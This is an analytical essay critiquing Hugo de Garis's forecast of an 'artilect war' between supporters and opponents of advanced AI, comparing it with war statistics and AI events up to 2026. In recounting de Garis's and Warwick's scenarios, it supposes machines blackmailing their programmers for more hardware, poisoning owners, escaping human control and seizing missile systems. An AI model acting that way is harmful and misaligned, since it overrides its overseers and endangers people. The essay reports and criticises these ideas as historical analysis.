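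A person can want a technology and warn people about it without contradiction. The work de Garis was defending was also dangerous to no one, since a CAM-Brain module could barely tell a moving line from random dots. Stopping it in 2001 would not have made anyone safer.

His reasons fit badly with the rest of the book, however. In the Cosmist chapter he had predicted that useful robots would become the basis of the world economy, and that company heads and defence ministries would then refuse to give them up. He called this process "creeping Cosmism", in which every institution wants its computers to be a little smarter. If he was right, the decades of useful machines would take the choice away. Someone who really wanted humanity to choose would have asked for limits before those industries grew, but he asked only for a debate.

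De Garis was also assuming that machines would approach human intelligence slowly. He called the period between their first signs of real intelligence and their explosive growth the "climbing time". He thought the public would need five to ten years to react, and would have that long because the brain is so complicated. He admitted that he might be wrong about the speed. If so, his advice to carry on for now would leave people no time to stop.

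De Garis did not leave the choice entirely to humanity either. He wrote that his "true goal" was to see humanity, "or at least a portion of it", go Cosmist and succeed in building artilects. If only a portion did so, it would be deciding for everyone else. He understood this, because he had his Terrans make the same complaint when they call the Cosmists arrogant for risking billions of lives that are not theirs.

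In chapter 8 de Garis asked himself whether he would continue if he knew for certain that his work would cause billions of deaths. He answered that his "cold Cosmist side" would push ahead but the rest of him found the idea totally repulsive, and he did not resolve the conflict. He had been less hesitant in his essay of that February, writing that the extinction of humanity would be a smaller tragedy than artilects never being created.

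### The audience votes

De Garis believed that most people were as divided as he was, based on votes he held at the end of his talks. In the version of the question he published in 2008, he asked whether humanity should build artilects even though very advanced ones might choose to exterminate it. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but the votes split around 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60.

He wondered at first whether people were voting more or less at random because the subject was so new to them. To find out, he described the horrors of gigadeath more vividly and gave the Terrans better arguments. The votes stayed near the middle, and he concluded that they reflected something deep. But random votes would have stayed near the middle too, whatever he said. Knowing the size of the audiences would help, but he didn't report it. If 25 people vote at random, they split 60/40 or wider about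 four times in ten, while 100 people do so only about one time in 18.

The voters had also chosen to attend a talk about artilects and had just listened to a Cosmist. They could vote only yes or no, so anyone who wanted to wait until the machines were safe had to choose one. Voting yes was easy because they did not expect to live to see the danger.

De Garis thought the even split would make the conflict more bitter, but his own description of the voters suggests otherwise. Many told him afterwards that they felt torn, and only a minority were clearly in one camp. People who can see both sides are unlikely to join a war of extermination. When he worked out how the war would start, he did not rely on the votes and instead assumed that most people would side with the Terrans once they were really frightened.

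## How the dispute was supposed to become a war that kills billions

In the first chapter of his manuscript, de Garis called a major war between Terrans and Cosmists in the second half of the 21st century "almost certain". He had lain awake trying to think of a realistic way to avoid it and had failed. In his February 2001 essay, he wrote, "I see no way out." But in chapter 6 of the manuscript, where he explained how the war would come about, he called his ideas tentative.

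### From household robots to a ban

De Garis gave reasons for most of the first half of the story. He expected an artificial brain industry to be established by 2010 and thriving by 2020, selling robots that clean, teach and keep people company. At first the robots would talk like small children, and their owners would joke about it. But each new model would talk better, and people would start to wonder how smart the companies would let the robots get.

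De Garis expected intellectuals to debate the question between 2000 and 2010, and thought they might then run out of things to say until the technology caught up. The public would also get bored with warnings. Once machines came close to human ability, priests and politicians would take up the issue. Terran extremists would sabotage companies and assassinate their heads, and leading researchers would need bodyguards. Even then, he thought most people would grudgingly accept the machines as long as nobody got hurt.

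That would change after a serious incident. De Garis relied on Murphy's law to argue that once machines are smart enough to do something really wrong, one of them eventually will. A household robot might poison its owners' drinks, soldier robots might get out of control, or a network of machines might blackmail its programmers for more hardware. The United Nations would then probably try to ban machines above a certain level of intelligence.

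Some countries would resist the ban. Japan, for example, could lose its lead in robotics and much of its income if it obeyed and China or Korea did not. Terran countries might impose an economic embargo on those that resisted. But countries that continued the banned work would probably suffer more incidents, and de Garis thought the most probable outcome was that every country would eventually go Terran.

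### A colony in the asteroid belt

De Garis wrote that from this point on his opinions were only "speculations". Terran governments would spy on researchers in their homes, especially if one person could build an artilect in a basement. The Cosmists, who would include some of the richest and most brilliant people alive, would form a secret society. They might consider founding their own state on Earth, with nuclear weapons, but the Terran nations could destroy it in a first strike.

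In de Garis's scenario, several hundred of them therefore move to an asteroid. They could pose as a mining company, or as a religious order that lives by mining, which would explain why nobody returns. The organizers might secretly give recruits truth drugs to check their loyalty. Inside the asteroid, the colonists would build artilects, along with weapons small enough to hide, such as microscopic plagues that destroy human brains or self-copying robots that eat all the plants.

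Eventually the Terrans find out and threaten to destroy the colony, and the colonists reveal their weapon. De Garis compared this standoff to the nuclear balance of terror between the United States and the Soviet Union. He then simply asked readers to imagine "that a war does break out."

If the Cosmists win, billions die, and the victors either take over the Earth or ignore it and build artilects the size of asteroids. If the Terrans win, they suppress the research even more brutally, but a few decades later another secret society tries again. De Garis thought this cycle might repeat several times until the Cosmists won.

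De Garis could only speculate about how the war would start, but he was almost certain it would happen because he thought many different routes led to it. In 2008 he described another route, this time without an asteroid. The Terrans seize the world government in a coup and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million, but the Cosmists have expected this and strike back.

Having several routes to war makes one more likely. Suppose a route has six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before. The route then has a 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, chance of leading to war. With four such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one leads to war is 70 per cent. But de Garis's routes are not independent, because they all need two sides that can fight a huge war and cannot settle their dispute. If either condition fails, every route fails.

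### Why not enforce the ban, or bargain?

Once every country has banned artilects, the Cosmists who still want to build them are outlaws, and governments usually deal with outlaws through the police. De Garis gave good reasons to think that some Cosmists would escape the police and that new ones would replace those who were caught, but people evade most bans without starting a war.

Both sides also have a strong reason to bargain, since a war could kill nearly all of them. De Garis thought they couldn't compromise because humanity either builds artilects or doesn't, and because the Terrans would consider human survival "non-negotiable". But the ban he described sets a limit on intelligence, which negotiators could raise or lower. They could also agree on inspections, or on a delay of 50 years.

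A better reason to expect bargaining to fail is that neither side could trust the agreement. Inspectors can't search every basement and asteroid, and each year of waiting might bring the artilects closer. In de Garis's 2008 version, the Terrans have only a limited time to strike before the artilects and Cyborgs become too powerful, and the Cosmists know this and arm themselves. Two sides in this position can end up at war even if both would prefer peace.

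The same pressure could weaken the balance of terror, because the Terrans might expect to lose everything just by waiting, which neither superpower expected in the Cold War. But attacking a colony that can kill billions in return is hardly safer than waiting, and the Cold War, which de Garis chose as his model, never became the war that people feared. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel review historians who see the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 as a turning point. It came close to nuclear war, and each side tried to conquer the other's half of Korea and failed. Afterwards the great powers managed their rivalry with more restraint, although they still fought many smaller wars. De Garis allowed for a series of artilect wars, but he expected the survivors of each to learn only how to fight the next one better.

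In chapter 8 he listed eight ways humanity might escape a catastrophe, and he doubted all of them. They include a quick Terran victory that kills only a few million people, artilects that leave peacefully for the stars, and a rescue by alien super-artilects. The list includes neither an agreement between the two camps nor engineers learning how to make artilects safe.

One of his objections also contradicts his own story. He wrote that a scenario in which the Cosmists flee into deep space and build artilects that leave the solar system "might just be the one that happens in reality", but he decided it was unlikely because billions of people on Earth would out-invent a small colony and catch it with a faster missile. In chapter 6, however, a small colony invents a better weapon than anyone on Earth has.

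### Two camps without two armies

De Garis had a "gut feeling" that a conflict would be major if two sides hated each other enough to kill and had equally advanced weapons. Hatred is enough for sabotage and assassinations, but the world wars also required armies, factories and taxes. Governments control these, and in de Garis's story every government eventually sides with the Terrans.

In chapter 4, de Garis had described a more likely pair of enemies, the United States and China, which he expected to race to build intelligent weapons. Both governments would protect their laboratories even if most of the public was Terran, and the more people objected, the more secret the work would become. Two nuclear powers that suspected each other of breaking a ban could fight a terrible war with hardly any committed Cosmists on either side. But he dropped this rivalry in chapter 6 and did not explain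 why the defence ministries would give in.

A movement can sometimes raise its own army. A religious movement started the Taiping Rebellion in 19th-century China, which killed tens of millions of people by the estimates that Spagat and colleagues cite. The rebellion is a good precedent for Cosmism as an armed faith, but the Taiping had large armies and held territory for more than a decade. The rebellion was also exceptional, since civil wars tend to be smaller than wars between states and relatively few become very large (Clauset, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, 2019). According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), the two kinds of war differ in ways that make it hard to tell whether they become large by the same process.

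The asteroid colony does not need an army, because its few hundred members have a weapon that can kill billions. But then the number of deaths depends almost entirely on the weapon, and hardly at all on how many people on Earth are passionate about artilects. If a group that small could make such a weapon, other small groups might use one for reasons unrelated to artilects.

### Why progress had to be slow

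One reader told de Garis that machines might improve too quickly for the two camps to form. De Garis said this criticism made him think the most, and he accepted its logic. If machines began improving rapidly soon after their first signs of intelligence, they could escape human control "in seconds". The artilects would then decide what happened to humanity, and it would no longer matter who had been a Cosmist or a Terran. People might still fight the machines, but he thought people would have no chance of winning.

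De Garis expected slow progress because he thought engineers would have to learn from the brain, which evolution put together as a "hodge-podge". Neuroscientists would work it out one piece at a time, and each piece would make the machines a little smarter. He therefore expected "partial disasters" to frighten the public well before any take-off. He later told Vice that he rejected the idea of a war between humans and machines because people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart.

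This follows if understanding the brain is the only way to build an intelligent machine. But de Garis had spent his career arguing that engineers can evolve circuits without understanding them. If they could evolve a whole mind this way, they could build intelligent machines before neuroscientists understood the brain, and nobody could predict how fast the machines would improve.

His dates also vary. In chapter 6 he had the artificial brain industry thriving by 2020, but in chapter 8 he thought it would take at least 50 years to begin making real achievements in the field. He put the climbing time before explosive growth at "decades" in chapter 8 and at 10 years or more in the glossary. He thought the war would not happen if the climbing time was less than about five years.

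De Garis wrote that people get used to a constant threat, so very slow progress could also prevent the war. The asteroid story needs even more precise timing. If the Terrans find the colony before its weapon is ready, they can destroy it, killing a few hundred people. If they find it after the artilects have taken off, they have to fight the artilects instead. Only a discovery between these two moments leads to the war he described. That period might be short, since he expected even the colony's first hand-held artilects to have far more processing power than a human and to need to design their own successors fairly soon.

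### Three points on a graph

De Garis got his figure of billions of deaths by extending a trend. A graph he published in 2008 shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, followed by "billions" for the artilect war. In his February 2001 essay, he had started instead from the 200 million people who died in all the wars, purges and genocides of the 20th century, a total far larger than the deaths in any single war.

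He did not publish a calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct one by assuming that the death toll of major wars grows exponentially. Take 4 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, which ended in 1815, and 65 million for the Second World War, which ended in 1945. The toll grew by a factor of about 16 in 130 years, so it doubled every 32 years. The 145 years from 1945 to 2090 allow about 4.5 more doublings, which gives

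65 million × 2^4.5 ≈ 1.5 billion.

The answer changes enormously with the choice of wars and estimates.

| First war | Second war | Doubling time | Deaths in 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiping Rebellion, 20 million | Second World War, 65 million | 48 years | 540 million |
| Napoleonic Wars, 4 million | Second World War, 65 million | 32 years | 1.5 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million | Second World War, 50 million | 23 years | 3.9 billion |
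| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million | Second World War, 100 million | 20 years | 17 billion |
| First World War, 20 million | Second World War, 75 million | 14 years | 91 billion |

The first row assumes a toll near the low end of "tens of millions" for the Taiping Rebellion, which ended in 1864. The third and fourth rows use the two ends of de Garis's range for the Second World War, and the last row uses the middle of that range. A toll of 17 billion is about twice the number of people alive today. No war can kill more people than there are, so the growth in death tolls would have to slow at some point, and the graph doesn't show when.

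De Garis had only three data points, two of them less than 30 years apart and none after 1945. The line through the figures of 4 million and 65 million deaths reaches about 216 million by 2001, but no war since 1945 had come close to killing even 65 million. He could have answered that the world had simply avoided a major war, which may be true, but he would still have had no evidence that the trend had continued over those 56 years.

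Population growth also accounts for part of the rise in deaths. The world had about 1 billion people in 1815 and 2.4 billion in 1945, so while the number of deaths rose by a factor of 16, the share of people who died rose by a factor of nearly 7, from 0.4 to 2.7 per cent. If a war in 2090 killed 2.7 per cent of a population of 10 billion, it would kill 270 million people, whereas 1.5 billion deaths would be 15 per cent of that population.

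Dividing by population is also flawed. Clauset objects that it treats everyone as equally likely to contribute to a war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. He found little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. The 270 million figure is therefore no more a forecast than the 1.5 billion, but it shows how much of de Garis's figure depends on wars continuing to kill a larger share of humanity.

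### Trends and extreme wars

Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, counting only battle deaths. He found that the sizes of wars with at least 7,061 deaths fit a power law, with the probability of *x* deaths proportional to *x*^(−1.53). The probability of at least *x* deaths is therefore proportional to *x*^(−0.53), so it falls by about 70 per cent when *x* increases tenfold.

Extreme cases are much more common in such a distribution than in most everyday quantities. Clauset gives the example of an America where heights follow a power law but keep their current average. About 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

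A power law can produce a graph like de Garis's without any underlying trend in the size of wars. The more wars there have been, the larger the largest one is likely to be. With Clauset's exponent, the typical size of the largest of *n* wars grows roughly as *n*^(1/0.53), or *n*^1.9, so doubling the number of wars raises it almost fourfold. A plot of only the record-breaking wars will therefore rise steeply even if the distribution of war sizes has not changed.

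Clauset found that the historical record is consistent with an unchanging risk of large wars. There were 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths from 1823 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003, but 62 per cent of his simulations with an unchanging risk had a period at least as peaceful as the later one. In the same model, there is a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

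Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached similarly grim results from 565 conflicts over two thousand years. The largest wars account for so much of the total toll that the average would seem to be infinite if the world's population did not limit it. After allowing for that limit, Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the true average at no less than about three times the recorded average. This supports de Garis's claim that the next great war could be far worse than any in the past. But Cirillo and Taleb also found that the time since the last of the largest conflicts does not help predict the next, which makes their work a poor basis for expecting one late in this century.

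Clauset's results also allow a rough estimate of the chance of a war that kills a billion people. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* reports his median waiting time for a billion battle deaths as 1,339 years, but battle deaths leave out civilians. The Second World War had 16.6 million battle deaths, about a quarter of the 65 million total. At the same ratio, a war that killed a billion people would have 250 million battle deaths, 15 times as many. Wars at least that large should be 15^(−0.53), or 0.24, times as frequent as wars at least as large as the Second World War. This lowers the 43 per cent chance per century to about one in eight, or about one in 15 for the half-century from 2050 to 2100.

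This estimate extends the curve far beyond any past war and ignores new weapons, so it could be badly wrong. The risk it gives is still frightening, but it is far below "almost certain" and covers wars fought for any reason.

Spagat and colleagues think Clauset's data obscure a decline in war because his list leaves out many 19th-century wars, counting only states that Britain or France recognized at the time. They used a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Until 1950, these wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year. At that rate there should have been 82 from 1951 to 2011, but there were 49. In the same period there were 28 wars that killed more than 4,178 soldiers, compared with about 40 expected at the earlier rate. There were too few very large wars to tell clearly whether those had also become rarer. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose 2019 work they review, found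 no significant change in the distribution of war sizes after the Second World War. These researchers disagree about whether war has declined or stayed the same, but none of them found the steady growth that de Garis's graph depends on.

De Garis could have based his case for gigadeath on the weapons alone, without the graph. He had written in 1989 that a nuclear war could kill billions, and a self-copying plague might do the same. But by 2001 nuclear weapons had existed for more than half a century without causing such a war. He still needed to show why the Terrans and Cosmists would use theirs, but at that point in his story he asked readers to imagine it.

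## How the forecast was received, and how it compares with events up to 2026

De Garis had trouble getting people to take his forecast seriously. An American literary agent who read an early draft of *The Artilect War* told him it was "quite well written" but so "fantastical" that it would be hard to sell. De Garis also spent about a year trying to persuade the Princeton ethicist Peter Singer to write a book about the ethics of building artilects. In a reply quoted by de Garis, Singer was not sure where to place de Garis's ideas between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

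People who were used to such ideas were not much kinder. Wired interviewed de Garis in August 1997 under the headline "The Architect of Man's Demise" and ran a second article, "The Brain Builder", that December. Members of the Extropians mailing list, who hoped that technology would overcome ageing and other human limits, discussed the interview at once. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, compared de Garis with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also imagined intelligent machines leaving for space. Moravec expected them to leave the Earth alone for some time while their skills matured. In de Garis's version, the Terrans chase the Cosmists into space to destroy them, so the Cosmists must develop weapons quickly. Finney joked that de Garis had "a ways to go before his machines take over", but did not say which version he believed.

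### The missing third team

In September 1999, a member of the list reposted the forecast in *Artilects & stuff*, adding a sarcastic note of agreement and directing readers to a website where they could join a Cosmist or a Terran team. Another member, Spike Jones, asked which team would suit someone who thought that artilects were extremely dangerous but could not be stopped for ever, and that responsible people therefore had to develop them carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, suggested the "Grown-Ups Team".

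Jones had found the main gap in the forecast with one question. Yudkowsky's other criticism was wrong because he thought de Garis expected the two camps to settle the matter in a "planetary debating match", when the quotation that opened the discussion predicted a war that would kill billions.

The list's members discussed de Garis again in June 2000, after Bryan Moss came across him on late-night television. Yudkowsky (2000) now wrote that de Garis seemed to treat the whole thing as a game and to enjoy "getting in front of television cameras and acting concerned". He saw no sign that de Garis really wanted to prevent the catastrophe he predicted. This is too harsh, because de Garis published his warning in a philosophy journal years before he had a machine to show on television. But Yudkowsky was right that de Garis offered few realistic remedies.

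Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later worked on existential risk at Oxford, thought de Garis was exaggerating and suspected that he was making the conflict more likely by setting it up in advance in a "cartoonish manner". Sandberg still credited him with trying to think ahead about how AI would affect people's ideologies. Moss thought even that was too generous. He asked whether feeling threatened by another person's abilities could ever be a legitimate concern and, if not, why a more capable machine should be treated like a nuclear weapon.

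One answer to Moss is that a machine, unlike a brilliant person, could copy itself and might not need other people. Sandberg's worry was more reasonable, but the labels have had little effect so far, and few people call themselves Cosmists or Terrans. De Garis's terms are generally neglected, but the newsletter article *Countdown to Gigadeath*, written by an opponent of AI, uses them to accuse some AI builders of being willing to sacrifice humanity for a "digital god".

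### Warwick and Joy

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading University in England, was giving a similar warning at the time. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), he wrote that if a superhuman with 1,000 times normal brain power were born, people could get rid of him by dropping him in the Thames at night, but an intelligent network would be much harder to get rid of. If it controlled a country's missiles, switching it off would leave the country defenceless, and it might decide to fire before an enemy's network did. Warwick expected humans to end up enslaved, kept on farms or kept as pets.

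Warwick's dates were much earlier than de Garis's. The publisher's description of *March of the Machines*, his book of the same year, said robots would be as intelligent as humans in about ten years. It also mentioned his proposal for an anti-proliferation treaty. By 2000, according to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines*, he thought instead that people's only hope was to turn themselves into cyborgs.

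De Garis nevertheless cast Warwick as an enemy. The wiki article *Hugo de Garis* quotes his account of asking Warwick which camp he belonged to and hearing that he was against building artilects. De Garis felt a shiver, because the answer reminded him of the early arguments among Russian revolutionaries that had ended in civil war. He then advertised a debate with Warwick in Zurich, on 22 March 2000, as the first shot in the artilect war. But Warwick wanted people to merge with machines, which makes him a poor Terran, as the wiki article points out, and the group that shared his view fitted de Garis's two camps least well.

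Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired in April 2000 about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work, which he called relinquishment. Yudkowsky found relinquishment as unrealistic as de Garis's two camps. Ben Goertzel, who later worked with de Garis in China, noted in his profile *Hugo de Garis* that de Garis, unlike Joy, was trying to build what he feared.

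De Garis also differed from both men about who would do the killing. Warwick feared the machines themselves, and Joy feared accidents and the misuse of technology by small groups. De Garis wrote in 2001 that he was the only person predicting that the rise of AI would probably lead to a major war between humans. This prediction was original, but it was the part of his forecast with the least support.

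Goertzel did not believe the artilect war would happen. He doubted that there would be another world war, and if there was one, he expected it to be about religion, money and national pride. But he expected the argument between supporters and opponents of AI to be a huge part of public life over the next century, "in a more complex manner than de Garis envisions" and mixed up with more familiar disputes. His forecast has described the 2020s better than de Garis's. People now argue about AI's effects on jobs, copyright, schools and electricity prices at least as much as about which species should be dominant.

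### Objections from AI researchers

Many researchers thought the whole subject was an embarrassment. Malcolm (2000), in *Why robots won't rule the world*, collected arguments against the idea that intelligent machines would replace humans. He noted that newspapers, television and magazines such as Scientific American had widely publicized the idea. He was surprised that so many well-educated people took it seriously, and for that reason thought it worth explaining why it was "silly". He was criticizing the general idea rather than de Garis in particular.

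The committee of Britain's largest AI society reacted the same way when the Royal Institution chose Warwick to give its Christmas lectures for children. Colton (2000) wrote on the committee's behalf in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* that Warwick was a "masterful self-publicist" whose views were far from those of most AI researchers. He quoted the broadcaster Jeremy Paxman, who had called Warwick "either a visionary or a publicity-mad lunatic", much like Singer's verdict on de Garis.

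Colton's main complaint was that the debate relied on stories instead of reasoned argument. But he also wrote that the committee's members refrained from predicting the long-term future of AI, in order to discourage people like Warwick. This policy had the opposite effect, because when experts won't discuss a question that interests the public, journalists ask someone who will.

### Did the machine sell the warning?

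De Garis used his machine, the CBM, to make his warning credible. The second chapter of his manuscript describes it at length and lists his Guinness record, his visiting professorships and his fellowship at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He then asks whether all this makes his political opinions more believable, and hopes that people who consider him a crank can see that he is "a competent crank".

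He was also experienced at publicity. In the 1980s he campaigned in the European media for what he called men's liberation and coined a vocabulary for it. By his own count, he made more than 150 media appearances in half a dozen countries. He wrote that this had taught him how to push a new ideology.

Journalists liked the combination of the machine and the warning. In January 2000 the Melbourne newspaper The Age introduced de Garis as a physicist who feared that his experiments might lead to the extermination of humanity. The article, which Colvin (2000) reposted in *AI*, also said that his machine would create a device of 75 million neurons within 12 months. A few months later, the Discovery Channel spent three weeks filming de Garis for a ten-minute documentary. Filming locations included a First World War cemetery at Ypres, a bleak landscape in Spain and the Belgian speech laboratory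 that had bought a CBM. Moss described the result as a mixture of nuclear explosions, human skulls and de Garis "looking serious next to his Brain Machine". De Garis expected the documentary to reach several hundred million people.

Showing the machine next to a mushroom cloud misled viewers about how close the danger was. The machine was still full of faults, and the best published circuits could do little more than fire at set times or tell a moving line from random dots.

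Even interested readers mostly had to rely on de Garis's own descriptions of the project. In *de Garis brain project*, Broderick (1996) passed on to the Extropians his statement that his group already had 10 million neurons and would reach a billion by 2001. Thirteen months later, Broderick returned to de Garis's website to check whether the project was still on schedule. The passage he copied into *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains* gave the same figure of 10 million neurons and the same assurance that the target would be met on time. It also contained new promises of a finished robot kitten by April 1999 and household cleaning robots some time after 2000.

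There is less evidence that the warning helped the machine. De Garis hoped that publicity would attract money, and he won his million-dollar Brussels grant in the same year as the Discovery film, but there is no evidence that the film led to the grant. ATR hired him before he became famous and let him go afterwards. The warning may even have hurt him with sponsors, since few governments want to fund research that its own leader says could lead to the extermination of the human race.

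The forecast's connection to CAM-Brain eventually worked against it too. De Garis had promised a brain by 2001 and did not deliver one, which made his other claims easy to dismiss. He had insisted that the forecast was separate from the project, because other people would succeed if he failed, and he was right to separate them. CAM-Brain's failure is evidence about his method and schedule, but hardly about what people would do if somebody built a better machine.

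### An apocalypse without salvation

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, took the forecast seriously as a kind of theology. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he placed de Garis in a group of authors led by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argued that their books follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and give the faithful new, purified bodies in an eternal kingdom. In the modern version, technological evolution takes God's place, and people escape their slow brains and mortal bodies by copying their minds into machines, where they live for ever.

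De Garis matches only part of this pattern. Geraci cites him on the need for a new religion, the limits of biological minds, the moral goodness of the coming change, and the suggestion that the laws of physics may make the rise of supremely intelligent machines inevitable. But Moravec and Kurzweil promise people a place in the new world, while a Cosmist accepts that people may not survive to see it. Only the Cyborgs can hope for anything like salvation. De Garis's forecast includes the gods and final battle of an apocalypse but leaves out the reward for the faithful, which is the part most likely to win converts.

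De Garis used the word "religion" himself, so he had no reason to object to it, and Geraci credits these authors with intellectual honesty about their spiritual claims. A prediction can resemble a religious one and still be correct. Geraci did not try to settle whether these predictions would come true. He was interested in how such books shape public debate and people's reasons for funding robotics, which does not depend on the predictions being correct.

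Geraci used Japan to show that this way of thinking about robots is not inevitable. In Shinto, both natural and manufactured objects can have a sacred quality, and when industrial robots were new, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals to welcome them into factories. De Garis spent eight years in Japan, but his forecast does not reflect this more relaxed attitude.

Geraci's reading has lasted better than de Garis's division of people into camps. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) applies Geraci's reading to current promises about AI, such as freeing the mind from the body.

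Later writers on AI risk made little use of de Garis's war forecast. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the most influential book on the subject, is mainly about how to control a machine and give it the right goals. In a 2015 survey of proposed responses to the risk, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy cited de Garis, who had wanted to raise the alarm, for the view that human extinction might not matter on a cosmic scale. They objected that he equated intelligence with value.

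The public debate also arrived later than he expected. In 2001 he thought it would spread from academics to politicians, priests and the general public within a few years. By 2012, according to *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), he expected two Hollywood films to make it mainstream by 2014. He was advising one of them, and Steven Spielberg never made the other, *Robopocalypse*. But 2014 was a good guess, because that year Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk both warned that AI could threaten humanity, and newspapers around the world reported it.

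### Trained networks instead of evolved ones

De Garis was wrong about how intelligent machines would arrive. He told Goertzel that real AI would have to wait until scientists could scan the brain, which he thought was "a decade or two" away, and that they would then analyse the scans on computers with molecular circuits. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Nobody has done the same for a human brain, which has about 86 billion.

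Engineers succeeded without the scans, using artificial neural networks as de Garis had, but training them instead of evolving them. A genetic algorithm changes some weights at random and tests only whether the total score improved. Training uses calculus to determine, for every weight at once, whether raising it would increase or reduce the error, and by how much.

The two-neuron network that illustrated de Garis's method shows the difference. Neuron 2 received signals of 10.54 and 7.48 through weights of 0.5 and −0.25, for a total of 3.40. Suppose the total should have been 5. The error is 1.60, and its square is 2.56. The slope of the squared error is −2 × 1.60 × 10.54 = −33.7 for the first weight and −2 × 1.60 × 7.48 = −23.9 for the second. Both slopes are negative, so both weights should go up. Raising each by a thousandth of its slope gives weights of 0.534 and −0.226, and the total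 becomes

0.534 × 10.54 − 0.226 × 7.48 ≈ 3.93.

One step has reduced the squared error by more than half. Random changes would work nearly as well with two weights, but with billions, a random change is very unlikely to push most of them in the right direction. Training can still compute all the slopes together.

This method was already well known when de Garis began his doctoral work. He chose evolution partly because he wanted outputs that changed over time. The CBM then made it hard to switch methods, because its CoDi neurons either fire or don't. A small change in a neuron's input usually has no effect on its output, so there is no gradient to follow.

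By December 2026 trained networks could hold fluent conversations, do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. De Garis had not expected true artilects in his lifetime, which he thought would last another 30 to 40 years. Today's systems fall far short of the artilects he envisioned, which would have trillions of trillions of times human ability, but they reached expert level in many kinds of intellectual work much sooner, and by a shorter route, than he thought possible.

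De Garis was right, more generally, that engineers could build capable networks without understanding them. Researchers still cannot fully explain how a large trained network produces its answers. But the success of these networks weakens his forecast of a war, which depended on slow progress. If engineers don't have to wait for neuroscience, the two camps may not have time to form.

De Garis was partly right about ordinary life. Since 2022, each new generation of chatbots has talked better than the last and made people wonder how far the improvement would go, much as he predicted. But he expected the talking to come from household robots that also cleaned and looked after the children. Conversation turned out to be much easier to automate than housework, and people mostly talk to AI through phones and computers.

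His commercial forecast was also wrong. In 1996 he expected brain-like computers to support a trillion-dollar industry in 20 years, and in 2001 he still put it 20 years away. No industry of evolved artificial brains existed in 2016 or 2021. Large investments came later and went to a different technology. He had hoped national projects would spend billions of dollars on artificial brains, but private companies have led the work.

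### A limit on machine intelligence

De Garis's best political prediction was that robot owners would ask whether there should be a limit on a machine's "AIQ", or artificial intelligence quotient, so that it was smart enough to be useful but not smart enough to be threatening.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a proposal much like this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

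The two ideas are closely similar, since both would cap intelligence at a set level. But de Garis expected a frightened public and the United Nations to demand the limit and the builders to resist it, whereas here the builders proposed it themselves. Their limit would also start above human ability and could rise as safeguards improve. De Garis ruled out this kind of compromise, although companies still have to agree to it and keep to it.

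The Terrans' demand for a ban has a close counterpart too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organization that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included leading AI researchers, religious leaders and politicians from opposing parties, which is roughly the coalition de Garis had predicted. But they wanted the prohibition to last only until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely, and strong public support for it. Because they would accept the risk on these conditions, which a Terran never would, they belong with Spike Jones's missing team.

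Yudkowsky has moved closer to the Terrans' position than most. In 2000 he mocked Joy for proposing relinquishment. In a March 2023 article for Time, he called for a worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of war. His proposal is the closest in the mainstream debate to de Garis's scenario, because it accepts armed conflict if necessary to prevent superintelligence. But he wanted states to enforce a treaty, and he did not suggest killing the people who disagreed with him.

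### Are there Cosmists now?

A few prominent people have come close to the Cosmist position. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that AI would inevitably succeed humans and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a founder of Google, had defended digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution, an argument very close to de Garis's Cosmist one. According to Tegmark, Page also accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for worrying about humans.

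Sutton's and Page's views do not show that a Cosmist movement exists. De Garis defined a Cosmist as someone who favours building artilects, and argued that this meant accepting the risk of human extinction. Both men may be Cosmists by that definition. But de Garis also expected Cosmists to think that humanity's survival mattered little compared with creating artilects, and a person can welcome intelligent successors without believing that.

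More people have taken de Garis's own position, warning about the machines while continuing to build them. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies have since built much more powerful systems. Like de Garis, people in this position often argue that others would build the machines anyway. He expected billions of people to feel as torn as he did once the debate took hold.

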